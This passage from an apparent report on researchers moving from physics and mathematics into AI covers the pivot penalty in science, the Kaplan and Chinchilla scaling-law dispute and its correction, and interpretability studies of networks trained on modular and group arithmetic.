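Hill and colleagues called a paper high-impact if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. Among papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were high-impact, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. The drop was smaller for patents, from 8.0% to 3.8%. The penalty for larger pivots has grown over the past five decades and appears in nearly every field.

Some of this penalty could be due to selection, since researchers whose work is going badly have more reason to try something else. Hill and colleagues therefore looked at events that researchers hadn't chosen. When a journal retracted a paper that other scientists had been building on, those scientists moved further from their earlier work than comparable colleagues did, and the impact of their papers fell. Selection is thus unlikely to explain the whole penalty.

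Hill and colleagues found that the penalty persisted across career stages, levels of productivity and kinds of collaboration, both with and without funding. The COVID-19 pandemic was the most favourable case, because papers on the disease attracted many more citations than usual, so a scientist could move far from their earlier work and still have a widely read paper. Even then, scientists from more distant fields did worse than those from nearby ones. AI safety may be similar at the moment, with demand for the subject raising newcomers' citations without removing their disadvantage relative to people already in the field.

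The data have two opposing biases. Large pivots led to publication less often, so the weakest attempts are probably missing and the true penalty for changing fields is larger than the published papers suggest. But citations depend on familiarity as well as quality. A newcomer has fewer colleagues who will notice the paper and may not know which earlier work readers expect it to discuss, so even a good paper can go uncited. Familiarity is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because patents from larger pivots also had less impact in the market, where buyers care little about the inventor's connections.

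The penalty applies to the move itself and needn't last a whole career. A physicist who stays in machine learning soon has a record there, and further papers then count as small pivots. The measure is based only on which journals physicists cite, so it doesn't distinguish those who bring a useful method from those who bring nothing. Some movers may benefit a great deal from their earlier training even if there is a penalty on average.

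### Mathematicians who changed topic

After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 300 of its mathematicians settled in the United States. They had worked largely in isolation from the West and were strong in particular areas, such as differential equations. Through no action of their own, American mathematicians in those areas suddenly had many new competitors, while those in other areas had almost none.

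In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran (2012) found that American mathematicians whose research overlapped most with that of Soviet émigrés became less productive relative to other American mathematicians. They were more likely to move to a lower-ranked institution or stop publishing, and less likely to write an exceptionally influential paper. *Cognitive Mobility* (2015), also by Borjas and Doran, found that Americans moved away from the topics that attracted the most émigrés rather than staying to learn from them.

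The design handles survivorship bias unusually well, because mathematicians who stopped publishing stay in the data as people with no papers. But it can't isolate how much changing topic lowered output, because mathematicians who kept their topic also faced more competition for a limited number of jobs and journal pages, which would have lowered their output anyway. The two findings together are consistent with a pivot penalty in mathematics, but they don't measure its size.

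*Prizes and Productivity* (2015), by the same economists, looks at mathematicians who had no need to change fields. It compares winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, with contenders of similar standing who didn't win. The two groups published at similar rates until the year of the award. Afterwards the winners published less, partly because they started exploring unfamiliar topics, which evidently take time to learn even for mathematicians of great ability.

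However, counting papers may be a poor way to judge these moves. David Mumford won the Fields Medal in 1974 for algebraic geometry and later turned to computer vision. In 1989, Mumford and Jayant Shah published a method for dividing an image into regions, and their paper became one of the standard references on the problem. A few results like that could be worth more to a field than many ordinary papers, but they would barely change an average.

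### Physicists in publication records

Zeng and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, studied physicists. They grouped each physicist's papers into topics by shared references and measured how often the physicist switched between topics. Frequent switching was associated with lower overall productivity when it came early in a career and higher productivity when it came later. At every stage, those who switched more had fewer citations per paper. The later-career result may again reflect survivorship bias, since only people who have done well enough to stay in research have a late career to measure, and they may be freer to explore.

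These are mostly moves within physics, and a switch from superconductors to magnets is weak evidence about how a switch to interpretability would go. None of the studies above follows physicists into machine learning and compares them with others who entered at the same time. Such a study would have to include everyone who tried. If 100 physicists attempt the move, 80 give up within two years and the other 20 go on to match their colleagues' citation counts, someone using only a database of machine-learning papers could conclude that physicists adapt well.

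Starting from physics journals creates the opposite problem, because people stop appearing in them when they change fields. The physicists who helped write the scaling-law papers would appear there only for their earlier work in physics.

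## Scaling laws: a physicists' result and its correction

A scaling law lets a company estimate a model's loss before paying to train it. Safety researchers care because such estimates also give some warning of more capable models. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) presented the best-known scaling laws. Two physicists led the work, and later researchers worked out why one of its main conclusions was wrong. The case can therefore show where the physicists' training helped and where it may have hurt.

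### What Kaplan and colleagues did

They trained many language models at OpenAI, from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of web text. They plotted the loss against the number of parameters *N*, the number of tokens *D*, and the compute *C* (the number of arithmetic operations used in training). The loss drops steeply and then flattens on ordinary axes, but on logarithmic axes, where each equal step multiplies a quantity by ten, the points fell close to a straight line.

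A straight line on logarithmic axes is a power law. For model size, the fit was

*L(N) = (N*<sub>c</sub>*/N)*<sup>0.076</sup>

where *N*<sub>c</sub> is a constant. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2<sup>−0.076</sup>, or 0.95, whether the model grows from one million parameters to two or from 500 million to a billion. The exponent was 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute spent as efficiently as possible. The compute trend held over eight orders of magnitude.

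A model's shape made little difference. One with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

Jared Kaplan has a Harvard doctorate in physics and was a professor at Johns Hopkins University, where he worked on quantum gravity and particle physics. He had talked with a funder about recruiting physicists before he joined OpenAI in 2019. Sam McCandlish has a Stanford doctorate in theoretical physics, according to his profile on The Org. The paper credits four of the other eight authors with the optimised code for the models, so the result also required engineering that Kaplan and McCandlish probably didn't learn in their doctorates.

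### Why physicists would look for a power law

When a magnet warms towards the temperature at which it loses its magnetism, its magnetisation falls as a power of the remaining temperature difference. Materials made of different atoms can share the same exponent, a phenomenon physicists call universality. Someone who has spent years on such problems will readily suspect a power law and expect its exponent not to depend on the details of the system. Kaplan and colleagues compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature regardless of what its molecules are.

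In a 2025 talk, *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI*, Kaplan recalled that when AI researchers said learning converged exponentially, he asked, "Could it just be a power law?" If loss fell exponentially with data, every extra billion tokens would cut it by the same fraction. Under a power law, each further cut of that size requires doubling the data.

Kaplan described the useful habit as looking for the largest trends and making them precise, not "literally applying quantum field theory to AI". Physics contributed a method here rather than content, although Kaplan also said that approximations for very large matrices, familiar in physics, had been somewhat useful. Kaplan didn't expect physics to help equally everywhere, and compared interpretability to biology and neuroscience.

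This is a recollection from about five years later by one person whose move to AI succeeded, and it can't separate the effect of training from that of ability. The Hertz Foundation's *Jared Kaplan, PhD* lists Kaplan as a 2005 fellow, so a competitive programme had selected Kaplan long before the move to AI.

The paper itself has a more specific trace of physics training. To describe how loss depends on size and data together, Kaplan and colleagues first wrote down conditions that any formula should meet. A change of vocabulary should only rescale the loss. With unlimited data, the formula should reduce to the law for size alone, and with unlimited parameters to the law for data alone. For large datasets, it should expand in whole-number powers of 1/*D*, a condition they admitted had weaker support. These led them to

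*L(N, D) = [(N*<sub>c</sub>*/N)*<sup>*α*<sub>N</sub>/*α*<sub>D</sub></sup> *+ D*<sub>c</sub>*/D]*<sup>*α*<sub>D</sub></sup>

where *α*<sub>N</sub> and *α*<sub>D</sub> are the exponents for size and data. Physicists often narrow down an unknown formula by its limits and expansions in this way before fitting anything.

### The power laws found earlier

Finding power laws in deep learning didn't require a team led by physicists. Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu reported them in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), two years before the physicists did, in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. They trained smaller versions of the best published models on larger and larger fractions of a dataset. Error fell as a power of the amount of data, with exponents between 0.07 and 0.35. A better architecture reduced the error but didn't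 change the exponent.

The paper doesn't give its authors' degrees, so some of them may have studied physics. But the procedure is ordinary machine learning, with a good deal of tuning. At each dataset size, the team searched for the best model size and in most cases also varied settings such as the batch size and learning rate.

The two discoveries were also not fully independent. Hestness and colleagues cite a 2016 speech-recognition study, with Dario Amodei as first author, which found that error fell as a power of the amount of data. Amodei later provided guidance for the OpenAI project. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) gave a formula covering both model size and data before the OpenAI paper appeared, and Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that it resembled theirs.

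They did go further than this earlier work by studying compute as well as size and data, covering a much wider range, and deriving a rule for dividing a compute budget between a larger model and more data. That rule was probably their most important addition, and it was the part that turned out to be wrong.

### How large a model to train

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. Running the model takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. So

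*C ≈ 6ND*

and with a fixed budget, a model twice the size can read only half as many tokens. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best *N* grows as *C*<sup>0.73</sup>, which leaves *D* to grow as *C*<sup>0.27</sup>. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that both should grow roughly as *C*<sup>0.5</sup>.

| Increase in compute | Model size, first rule | Data, first rule | Model size and data, second rule |
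|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.4 times | 1.9 times | 3.2 times each |
| 100 times | 29 times | 3.5 times | 10 times each |
| 1,000 times | 155 times | 6.5 times | 32 times each |

The difference cost AI companies a lot of money. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. Other companies then trained larger models on about the same amount of text.

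Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. In one of their three methods, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of several sizes at each. For a given budget, a model that is too small can't make full use of the text, and one that is too large is trained on too little of it, so the loss is lowest at a size in between. This best size grew as *C*<sup>0.49</sup>, where *C* is compute. Another method, which took the lowest loss reached at each level of compute across all the training runs, gave an exponent of 0.50.

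The remaining method fitted a formula,

*L(N, D) = E + A/N*<sup>*α*</sup> *+ B/D*<sup>*β*</sup>

where *E* is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. Replacing *D* with *C*/6*N* and setting the derivative with respect to *N* to zero gives an optimal size that grows as *C* to the power *β*/(*α* + *β*). If loss falls equally fast with size and with data, then *α* = *β* and the exponent is exactly one half. The fitted values gave 0.46.

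They then tested the rule by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but with 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and 1.4 trillion training tokens instead of 300 billion. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, more than 7 percentage points above Gopher. This result is better evidence than any of the fits because the prediction could have failed.

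### Why the first exponent was too high

Hoffmann and colleagues reasonably suspected the learning rate schedule, but it turned out to explain little of the difference. The learning rate sets how far the parameters move at each update, and researchers usually reduce it towards the end of training. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every model, so short runs ended before the rate had come down.

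*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the original procedure and then corrected it step by step, using over 900 training runs. The table shows the exponent for model size after each step on one of the paper's two datasets. The last step also went back to a constant learning rate.

| Procedure | Exponent |
|---|---|
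| Close copy of the original | 0.84 |
| Count the last layer's compute | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Fit the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size, learning rate and an averaging setting, with no decay | 0.50 |

The series starts above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues first measured 0.88. They knew that their batch size, the amount of text per update, was inefficient, and correcting for this lowered their estimate to 0.73. When Porian and colleagues kept the first two mistakes, in the last layer and the warmup, but used well-tuned settings, they got 0.72. So those two mistakes caused most of the gap between the published 0.73 and 0.50.

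The last layer, which produces the next-token probabilities, has parameters for each of the 50,257 entries in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out of their count. In one of their small models, with 2 layers of width 128, the parts they counted had about 0.4 million parameters and the last layer had 6.4 million, or 94% of the total. In a model with 48 layers of width 1,600, the last layer's share was 5%. Small models therefore seemed to need much less compute than they did. This made the estimated best model size too small at low compute budgets. The error shrank as budgets grew, so the estimate rose too fast.

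Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found the counting problem almost entirely with algebra. If models keep the same proportions as they grow, most of their parameters increase as the cube of the width, while the parameters tied to the vocabulary increase only in proportion to it. The total is *N + ωN*<sup>1/3</sup>, where *N* leaves out the vocabulary parameters and *ω* is a constant. Pearce and Song put this into Hoffmann's formula, simulated 20 models in the original size range, and got an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published constants they used. They also trained five tiny models and got 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the vocabulary parameters. They didn't identify the warmup problem.

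Warmup is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues warmed up every model for 3,000 updates, or about 1.6 billion tokens. For small models that was often longer than an entire efficient run, so these models needed extra data to finish warmup. Porian and colleagues instead used as many warmup tokens as the model had parameters, or 5 million for their smallest model.

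No physics course covers how to set warmup, batch size or learning rate. People learn this by training many networks. The same is true of the averaging setting in the last row of the table, which determines how long the size of past updates affects the training algorithm. Kaplan and colleagues did warn that they might have failed to tune a setting that affected scaling, and that they hadn't tried higher learning rates for short runs.

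The counting mistake may owe something to physics. Kaplan and colleagues left out the vocabulary parameters because models of different depths then fell on a single line. Physicists often take this kind of merging as a sign that they have found the right variable. Here the tidier count left out parameters that made up most of a small model and almost none of a large one. But it would be unfair to call this a typical physicist's error, because a good physicist also asks what the discarded terms would have changed, and many later machine-learning studies counted parameters the same way.

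A clean power law can also have the wrong exponent. When Porian and colleagues reproduced the original procedure, their straight-line fit had an *R*<sup>2</sup> of 0.999 (1 would be a perfect fit), slightly better than the 0.997 of the fully corrected version. The 95% confidence interval for the exponent ran from 0.82 to 0.85, far from the corrected value of about 0.5. Such an interval covers random scatter but not what experimental physicists call systematic error, a mistake that affects the whole experiment. Kaplan and McCandlish are both theorists, and their tables of fitted exponents give no uncertainties. Experimentalists practise looking for systematic errors, though one case can't show that they would have done better.

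In the original paper, Kaplan and colleagues had also noticed that their formulas would contradict each other at around a trillion parameters, where the predicted loss fell below the limit set by the slowly growing dataset. The predicted loss fell as *C*<sup>−0.05</sup>, while the limit fell only as about *C*<sup>−0.03</sup>. They attributed the conflict to language itself rather than to their rule, suggesting that this might be the point at which language models reach their maximum performance. If the data had grown as the square root of compute, the limit would have fallen as *C*<sup>−0.048</sup> and most of the conflict would have gone away.

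### Who made the correction

Jordan Hoffmann, the correction's first author, had also studied physics, so this was not simply a case of machine-learning specialists correcting physicists. He earned bachelor's degrees in physics and mathematics at Johns Hopkins in 2014, while Kaplan was teaching there, and then studied applied mathematics at Harvard, according to the Krell Institute's profile page, *Jordan Hoffmann*. He was one of four equal contributors in a team of 22. The two 2024 papers give their authors' affiliations but not their degrees.

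Using larger models may have done more to correct the exponent than any researcher's academic training. Most of the models that Hoffmann and colleagues analysed had over 500 million parameters, while many of Kaplan's had under 100 million. Porian and colleagues note that all the problems they found shrink with scale, because the last layer becomes a small part of the model, a fixed warmup becomes a small part of the run, and the choice of settings matters less. Hoffmann and colleagues could therefore get nearly the right exponent even though their explanation of Kaplan's error was mostly wrong.

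### Why the exponents take the values they do

By the early 1990s, researchers had used statistical mechanics to predict that error falls as a power law in the amount of training data. Hestness and colleagues later measured power laws too, but their exponents were 0.07 to 0.35, well below the predicted values of 0.5, 1 or 2.

Kaplan and colleagues mention, as a rough interpretation, that such exponents may be small because text has many relevant features. If examples lie along a line, doubling their number halves the distance between neighbours. In ten dimensions, halving the distance takes 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, times as many examples. If a model's error is proportional to that distance, it falls as *D*<sup>−1/10</sup>, and 1/10 is close to the measured 0.095. Kaplan later co-wrote a fuller theory, published in 2024.

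Other theorists study simplified models they can solve exactly. Alexander Atanasov, who worked on topics close to string theory before turning to machine learning, analyzed one such model with Blake Bordelon and Cengiz Pehlevan. Porian and colleagues cite two 2024 analyses that derive the exponent of 0.5 for model size, one for a simple regression model and one for data generated by a very wide two-layer network. These derivations are closer to content transfer than anything in the original discovery, but Hoffmann and colleagues had already measured the value, so neither counts as a successful prediction.

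### Scaling laws in 2025 and 2026

The exponent of about 0.5 has held up, but some details of Hoffmann's paper have not. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues partly reconstructed Hoffmann's data and questioned the reported confidence intervals. Their refitted formula gives an exponent of 0.51 rather than 0.46, which is closer to the results of the other two methods.

*Skaling* (2026) brings back part of the physicists' formula. It combines Kaplan's approach, in which the effects of size and data interact, with Hoffmann's, which adds them. On one large set of training runs, its error was 0.41 within the range of the data and 0.47 when predicting larger models, compared with 0.77 and 1.48 for Hoffmann's formula. For the most distant predictions, the two formulas were about equally accurate when fitted to the full set of runs.

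Developers also deliberately depart from the optimal size. Hoffmann's rule, about 20 tokens per parameter, minimises only the compute used in training. A smaller model trained on more text is better when the compute needed to run it afterwards is counted too, and Porian and colleagues noted in 2024 that training past the optimal point was increasingly common. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for doing tasks well, has also become a major part of training, and Kaplan said in 2025 that it shows scaling trends too. He mostly uses scaling laws to check whether a training run has gone wrong.

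The main limitation of these laws for safety is that they predict loss rather than capabilities. Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that a smooth fall in loss could hide sudden changes in what a model can do. Even if a formula predicts the loss of next year's model to within a few percent, researchers still have to test directly whether the model can find security flaws in software.

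## Explaining networks trained on group arithmetic

Small networks trained on arithmetic reliably show the kind of sudden change in ability that Kaplan and colleagues warned about. Mathematicians understand the task completely, so researchers can compare what a network does with what theory suggests. This work includes the clearest examples of content transfer from pure mathematics to interpretability, though in one of them the borrowed theory led researchers to claim more than they had shown.

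### Grokking

Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. There are 113 × 113, or 12,769, possible sums. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a very small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 30% of these sums. It soon got all of them right but did badly on the rest, so it had memorised the answers. Its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Power and colleagues first reported this delayed generalisation, called grokking, in 2022.

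Grokking depends on the training conditions. Nanda and colleagues used weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. Without weight decay or something similar, their networks never generalised. With enough training data, the delay before generalisation disappeared.

### Numbers as waves

Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the network adds. It places each number *a* on a circle at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*, and stores the point's coordinates, cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*). Later layers combine the coordinates of the two inputs using identities from school trigonometry, such as

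*cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)*

The last layer gives each possible answer *c* the score

*cos(w(a + b − c))*

which is highest when *a* + *b* − *c* is zero or a multiple of 113.

A smaller clock makes this easier to follow. Take addition modulo 7 with *w* = 2π/7. The sum 3 + 5 is 8, which is 1 on this clock, and the scores are:

| Answer *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
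| Score | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

There is no separate step for subtracting 7, because a full turn of the circle leads back to the same point.

With 113 numbers, a single wave barely separates the right answer, which scores 1, from the highest-scoring wrong answer, which scores 0.998. The main network therefore added up five waves, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer off by 8 scores 0.998 on the first wave but −0.99 on the second. If the five waves count equally, the right answer totals 5 and this wrong one totals 1.4.

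The evidence for this account is strong. A weighted sum of the five cosine scores explained 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. Replacing the outputs with this sum lowered the test loss by about 80%, so the part the sum left out was mostly noise. Removing any one of the five waves raised the loss a lot, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70%.

### Watching the circuit form

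Once they knew the five waves, Nanda and colleagues could measure two losses at earlier stages of training. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five waves remain in its output, and it falls as the general method develops. Excluded loss is the loss on the training sums with the five waves removed, and it rises as the network stops relying on memory.

The network memorised answers for the first 1,400 passes. From then until about pass 9,400, the wave method grew steadily, although accuracy on unseen sums barely changed. Accuracy then improved suddenly in the last stage, as weight decay removed the remaining memorised answers. A similar measure could help researchers detect a dangerous ability before it appeared in a model's behaviour.

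These measures are far from that. They rely on knowing which waves the finished network will use, and Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, still describes grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated progress measures most completely.

Breaking a function into waves is Fourier analysis, so this is content transfer, but not specifically from pure mathematics, since physicists and engineers also learn Fourier analysis. The paper credits Tom Lieberum with finding the periodic patterns and Nanda with working out the algorithm. It lists affiliations but not degrees.

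### Groups and representations

A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them to get an element of the set. One element changes nothing, every element can be undone by an element of the set, and bracketing a longer combination differently doesn't change the result. The numbers 0 to 112 form a group under addition that wraps around to 0 after 112. The 120 ways of rearranging five cards also form a group, called *S*<sub>5</sub>, in which the order of combination matters. For example, starting from ABC, swapping the first two cards and then the last two gives BCA, while doing the swaps in the opposite order gives CAB.

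A representation assigns each element a matrix, a square table of numbers that rotates, reflects or otherwise transforms space. Combining two elements must correspond to multiplying their matrices. For a clock, the matrices can be rotations of a circle. If you label the corners of a tetrahedron with four cards, every shuffle of the cards is a rotation or reflection of the tetrahedron. Five cards need the equivalent shape in four dimensions. *S*<sub>5</sub> has seven basic representations from which all the others can be built. One of them assigns +1 or −1 according to whether a shuffle takes an even or odd number of swaps.

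### An algorithm for every group

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks use these matrices. If *ρ(a)* is the matrix for *a*, the network looks up *ρ(a)* and *ρ(b)*, multiplies them, and gives each possible answer *c* the score

*trace of ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c)*<sup>−1</sup>

where the trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. For the right answer, the product is the matrix that leaves everything in place, which has the largest possible trace. A rotation of the plane by an angle *θ* has trace 2 cos *θ*, so for clock addition the score is 2 cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). The trigonometric method was therefore a special case of a formula that works for every finite group.

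The project began with a conversation at a party, where Joe Benton and Sam Marks saw the connection between representation theory and shuffles. Marks came up with the core idea, and Nanda completed the algorithm.

Chughtai and colleagues tested it on seven groups. In their main *S*<sub>5</sub> network, scores from two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the outputs. Removing the part of the neurons' activity that matched the larger representation's *ρ(ab)* raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 expected from random guessing.

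The multiplication step had less support. Among the neurons tied to the larger representation, only 11.3% of the variance matched *ρ(ab)*. Most of the rest matched *ρ(a)* or *ρ(b)* separately, and 12.1% matched none of the three. Chughtai and colleagues suggested that this unmatched variance was a side effect of multiplying with a ReLU, a non-linear function that replaces negative numbers with zero. They didn't work out how the ReLUs would carry out the multiplication.

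### Sorting shuffles instead of multiplying matrices

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network but reached a different explanation, based on cosets. Suppose someone sorts the 120 shuffles into five boxes by where each sends the first card. The shuffles that leave the first card in place form a subgroup, a smaller group inside the larger one, and the five boxes are its cosets.

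In 128 networks trained on shuffles of five cards and 100 trained on shuffles of six, nearly every neuron received almost the same input for all the shuffles in a coset. Stander and colleagues worked out what such a neuron could be doing. Suppose it detects whether two shuffles in a row move the card in place 5 to place 1. The first shuffle sends that card to some place, and the second brings a card from some place to place 1. If these two places are the same, the card that started in place 5 ends up in place 1. The neuron receives −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 depending on the first place, and 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 depending on the second, so the two numbers add up to zero exactly when the places match.

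If they don't match, either this neuron or a partner with opposite signs fires and counts against every answer that would move card 5 to place 1. Together, the neurons for all 25 combinations of card and place eliminate every wrong answer without needing matrix multiplication.

Stander and colleagues were disputing work by Nanda, who had told them to "not hold back". They found no sign of the matrix products, apart from the trivial case of +1 and −1. They argued that the patterns from representation theory were a by-product, because a function that is constant on cosets automatically lines up with a few representations.

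### Causal tests that a wrong explanation could pass

Stander and colleagues also tested the coset explanation by altering their networks and checking that accuracy changed as it predicted. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then repeated the tests on networks trained to add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the only subgroups are the whole group and the one containing only 0, so the coset explanation cannot apply. The table shows average accuracy over 128 networks for each task.

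| Change to the network | Shuffles of five cards (Stander and colleagues) | Addition modulo 53 (Wu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the codes for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's code | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace the ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise averaging +1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise averaging −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

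Every change had the same kind of effect on both. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which makes negative numbers positive instead of zero, lowered the loss in both cases. Stander and colleagues had considered this strange and counted it in favour of cosets, but Wu and colleagues found a more general reason. The ReLU of *x* equals half of *x* plus half of |*x*|, and the *x* parts cancel when the network sums its neurons. Switching to the absolute value therefore roughly doubles the neurons' output, which raises the probability that an already correct network assigns to the right answer.

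An intervention can support one explanation over another only if the two predict different results. For instance, swapping the input codes will ruin any network that encodes its two inputs differently, whatever algorithm it uses. Treating a successful prediction as proof of an explanation is the invalid inference that the English mathematics pupils had learned to avoid.

A similar mistake was easy to make here because the matrix algorithm is elegant. A network that implemented it would solve the task, but any method that respects the group's structure is likely to leave traces that representation theory can describe. Finding those traces therefore doesn't show that the network multiplies matrices.

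### A proof as a test

Wu and colleagues argued that both accounts described real patterns but left out how the neurons work together. Their explanation starts with a set of points that a representation moves onto one another, like the corners of the tetrahedron. Each neuron's input from a shuffle is the position of one corner after the shuffle has moved it, measured along a fixed direction. All the shuffles that send that corner to the same place give the same input, which explains the cosets. The representation's matrices move the corners, which explains the patterns Chughtai and colleagues saw.

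Unlike the others, the new account also specifies that each set of points has a neuron for every pair of corners, and that all these neurons measure along the same direction. The coset account allowed a neuron to use any numbers, as long as the right ones cancelled. In matrix terms, Wu's formula compares *ρ(c)* with *ρ(a) M ρ(b)*, where *M* is a fixed matrix that depends on the network. The earlier algorithm is the case where *M* is the identity matrix.

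This explained a puzzling result from the earlier work, that networks learn one of the two four-dimensional representations of *S*<sub>5</sub> much more often than the other. Wu and colleagues found that the smallest suitable set of points has 5 members for the common one and 10 for the rare one, so a full circuit takes 25 or 100 of the 128 neurons in their networks.

For a stricter test, they turned the explanation into a proof of each network's accuracy. A program first builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. Because this network is symmetric, it gives the right answer the highest score by the same margin for all 14,400 pairs of shuffles, so the program needs to check only one pair. It then calculates the most that the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones. Wherever the margin is larger than this difference, the real network must also give the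 right answer. A bad explanation would lower the accuracy that the program can guarantee, but the guarantee would still be true.

Wu and colleagues tried this on 100 networks. For 45% of them, the proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds to check every pair directly. The average guarantee was only 50.4%, because the proof guaranteed nearly 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the rest. A similar proof based on cosets guaranteed 0% for every network.

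The coset result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Wu and colleagues had to write that proof themselves and acknowledge that some of its worst-case assumptions may have been too pessimistic. Their failures with their own explanation are more informative. All 100 networks showed both the representation and coset patterns, but in many of them the weights didn't fit that explanation. The failed proofs had led them to look for these exceptions.

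Saving a second and a half has no practical value in itself. A proof would be much more useful for a language model, which has far too many possible inputs to check individually. But this method first requires a nearly complete explanation of the network.

### How much credit the mathematics deserves

Knowledge of algebra was necessary here. Stander and colleagues note that functions on groups are an uncommon topic in machine learning, and someone who didn't know what a coset was would have had trouble recognising one in a histogram. However, none of the three papers lists its authors' degrees, so we can't tell from them whether the researchers learned this algebra in a mathematics course. Researchers also chose these tasks because the theory already existed, which favours people who know it. The results therefore provide little evidence of how often such knowledge will help with a network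 whose task has no theory.

The correction needed more algebra, but it also needed a control, a group for which the coset explanation couldn't be true. The habit of looking for controls, which the police-chief question tested, comes from experimental method rather than mathematics.

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) extends Fourier analysis to arbitrary finite groups and uses it to prove which representations a network learns.

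### The clock and the pizza

Networks can learn even clock addition in more than one way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. They called Nanda's method the clock, because it adds two angles. Some of their networks used a different method, which they called the pizza. The team was at MIT, included the physicist Max Tegmark, and received part of its funding through a US physics grant.

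A pizza network also puts the numbers on a circle, but it then takes the midpoint between the two inputs. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which slice of the circle the midpoint falls in. The weakness of this method is opposite points. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The score is

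*|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))*

which shrinks towards zero as the two inputs approach opposite sides. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes the difference as adding angles or adding vectors.

Attention is the part of a transformer that controls how information moves between positions in the input. In a network with its attention held constant, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the scores from a single circle, while the clock formula explained only 75%. Using several circles compensated for the weakness at opposite points, raising the share of correct sums from 32.8% with one circle to 91.4% with three.

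Zhong and colleagues then varied attention strength and network width. They found a sharp boundary between the two methods: networks with stronger attention tended to use the clock, and wider networks tended to use the pizza. This looks like method transfer, because physicists map the phases of a material in the same way, by varying temperature and pressure. But this paper doesn't list its authors' degrees either.

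Both algorithms start from circles, so a researcher who found circles and stopped there could easily have named the wrong one. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had clearly circular codes, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers.

More recent work suggests that the two methods may have a common basis. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), both approximately apply the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 17 is the only number below 35 that leaves 2 when divided by 5 and 3 when divided by 7. In a pizza network for addition modulo 59, some neurons respond similarly to numbers about 4 apart, as if these formed a coset, though exact cosets of this kind don't exist because 59 is prime. If approximate cosets count, Wu's networks for addition modulo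 53 may have used a relative of the coset method, which would make them a weaker control than they seemed.

### Arithmetic in language models

Researchers disagree about whether work on such small networks helps with the most capable systems, but some have looked for the same mechanisms in mid-sized language models. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters add numbers below 100. They found that the models store a number as a helix, which combines a straight line with circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100. The circle of period 10 gives the last digit, and the line gives the approximate size.

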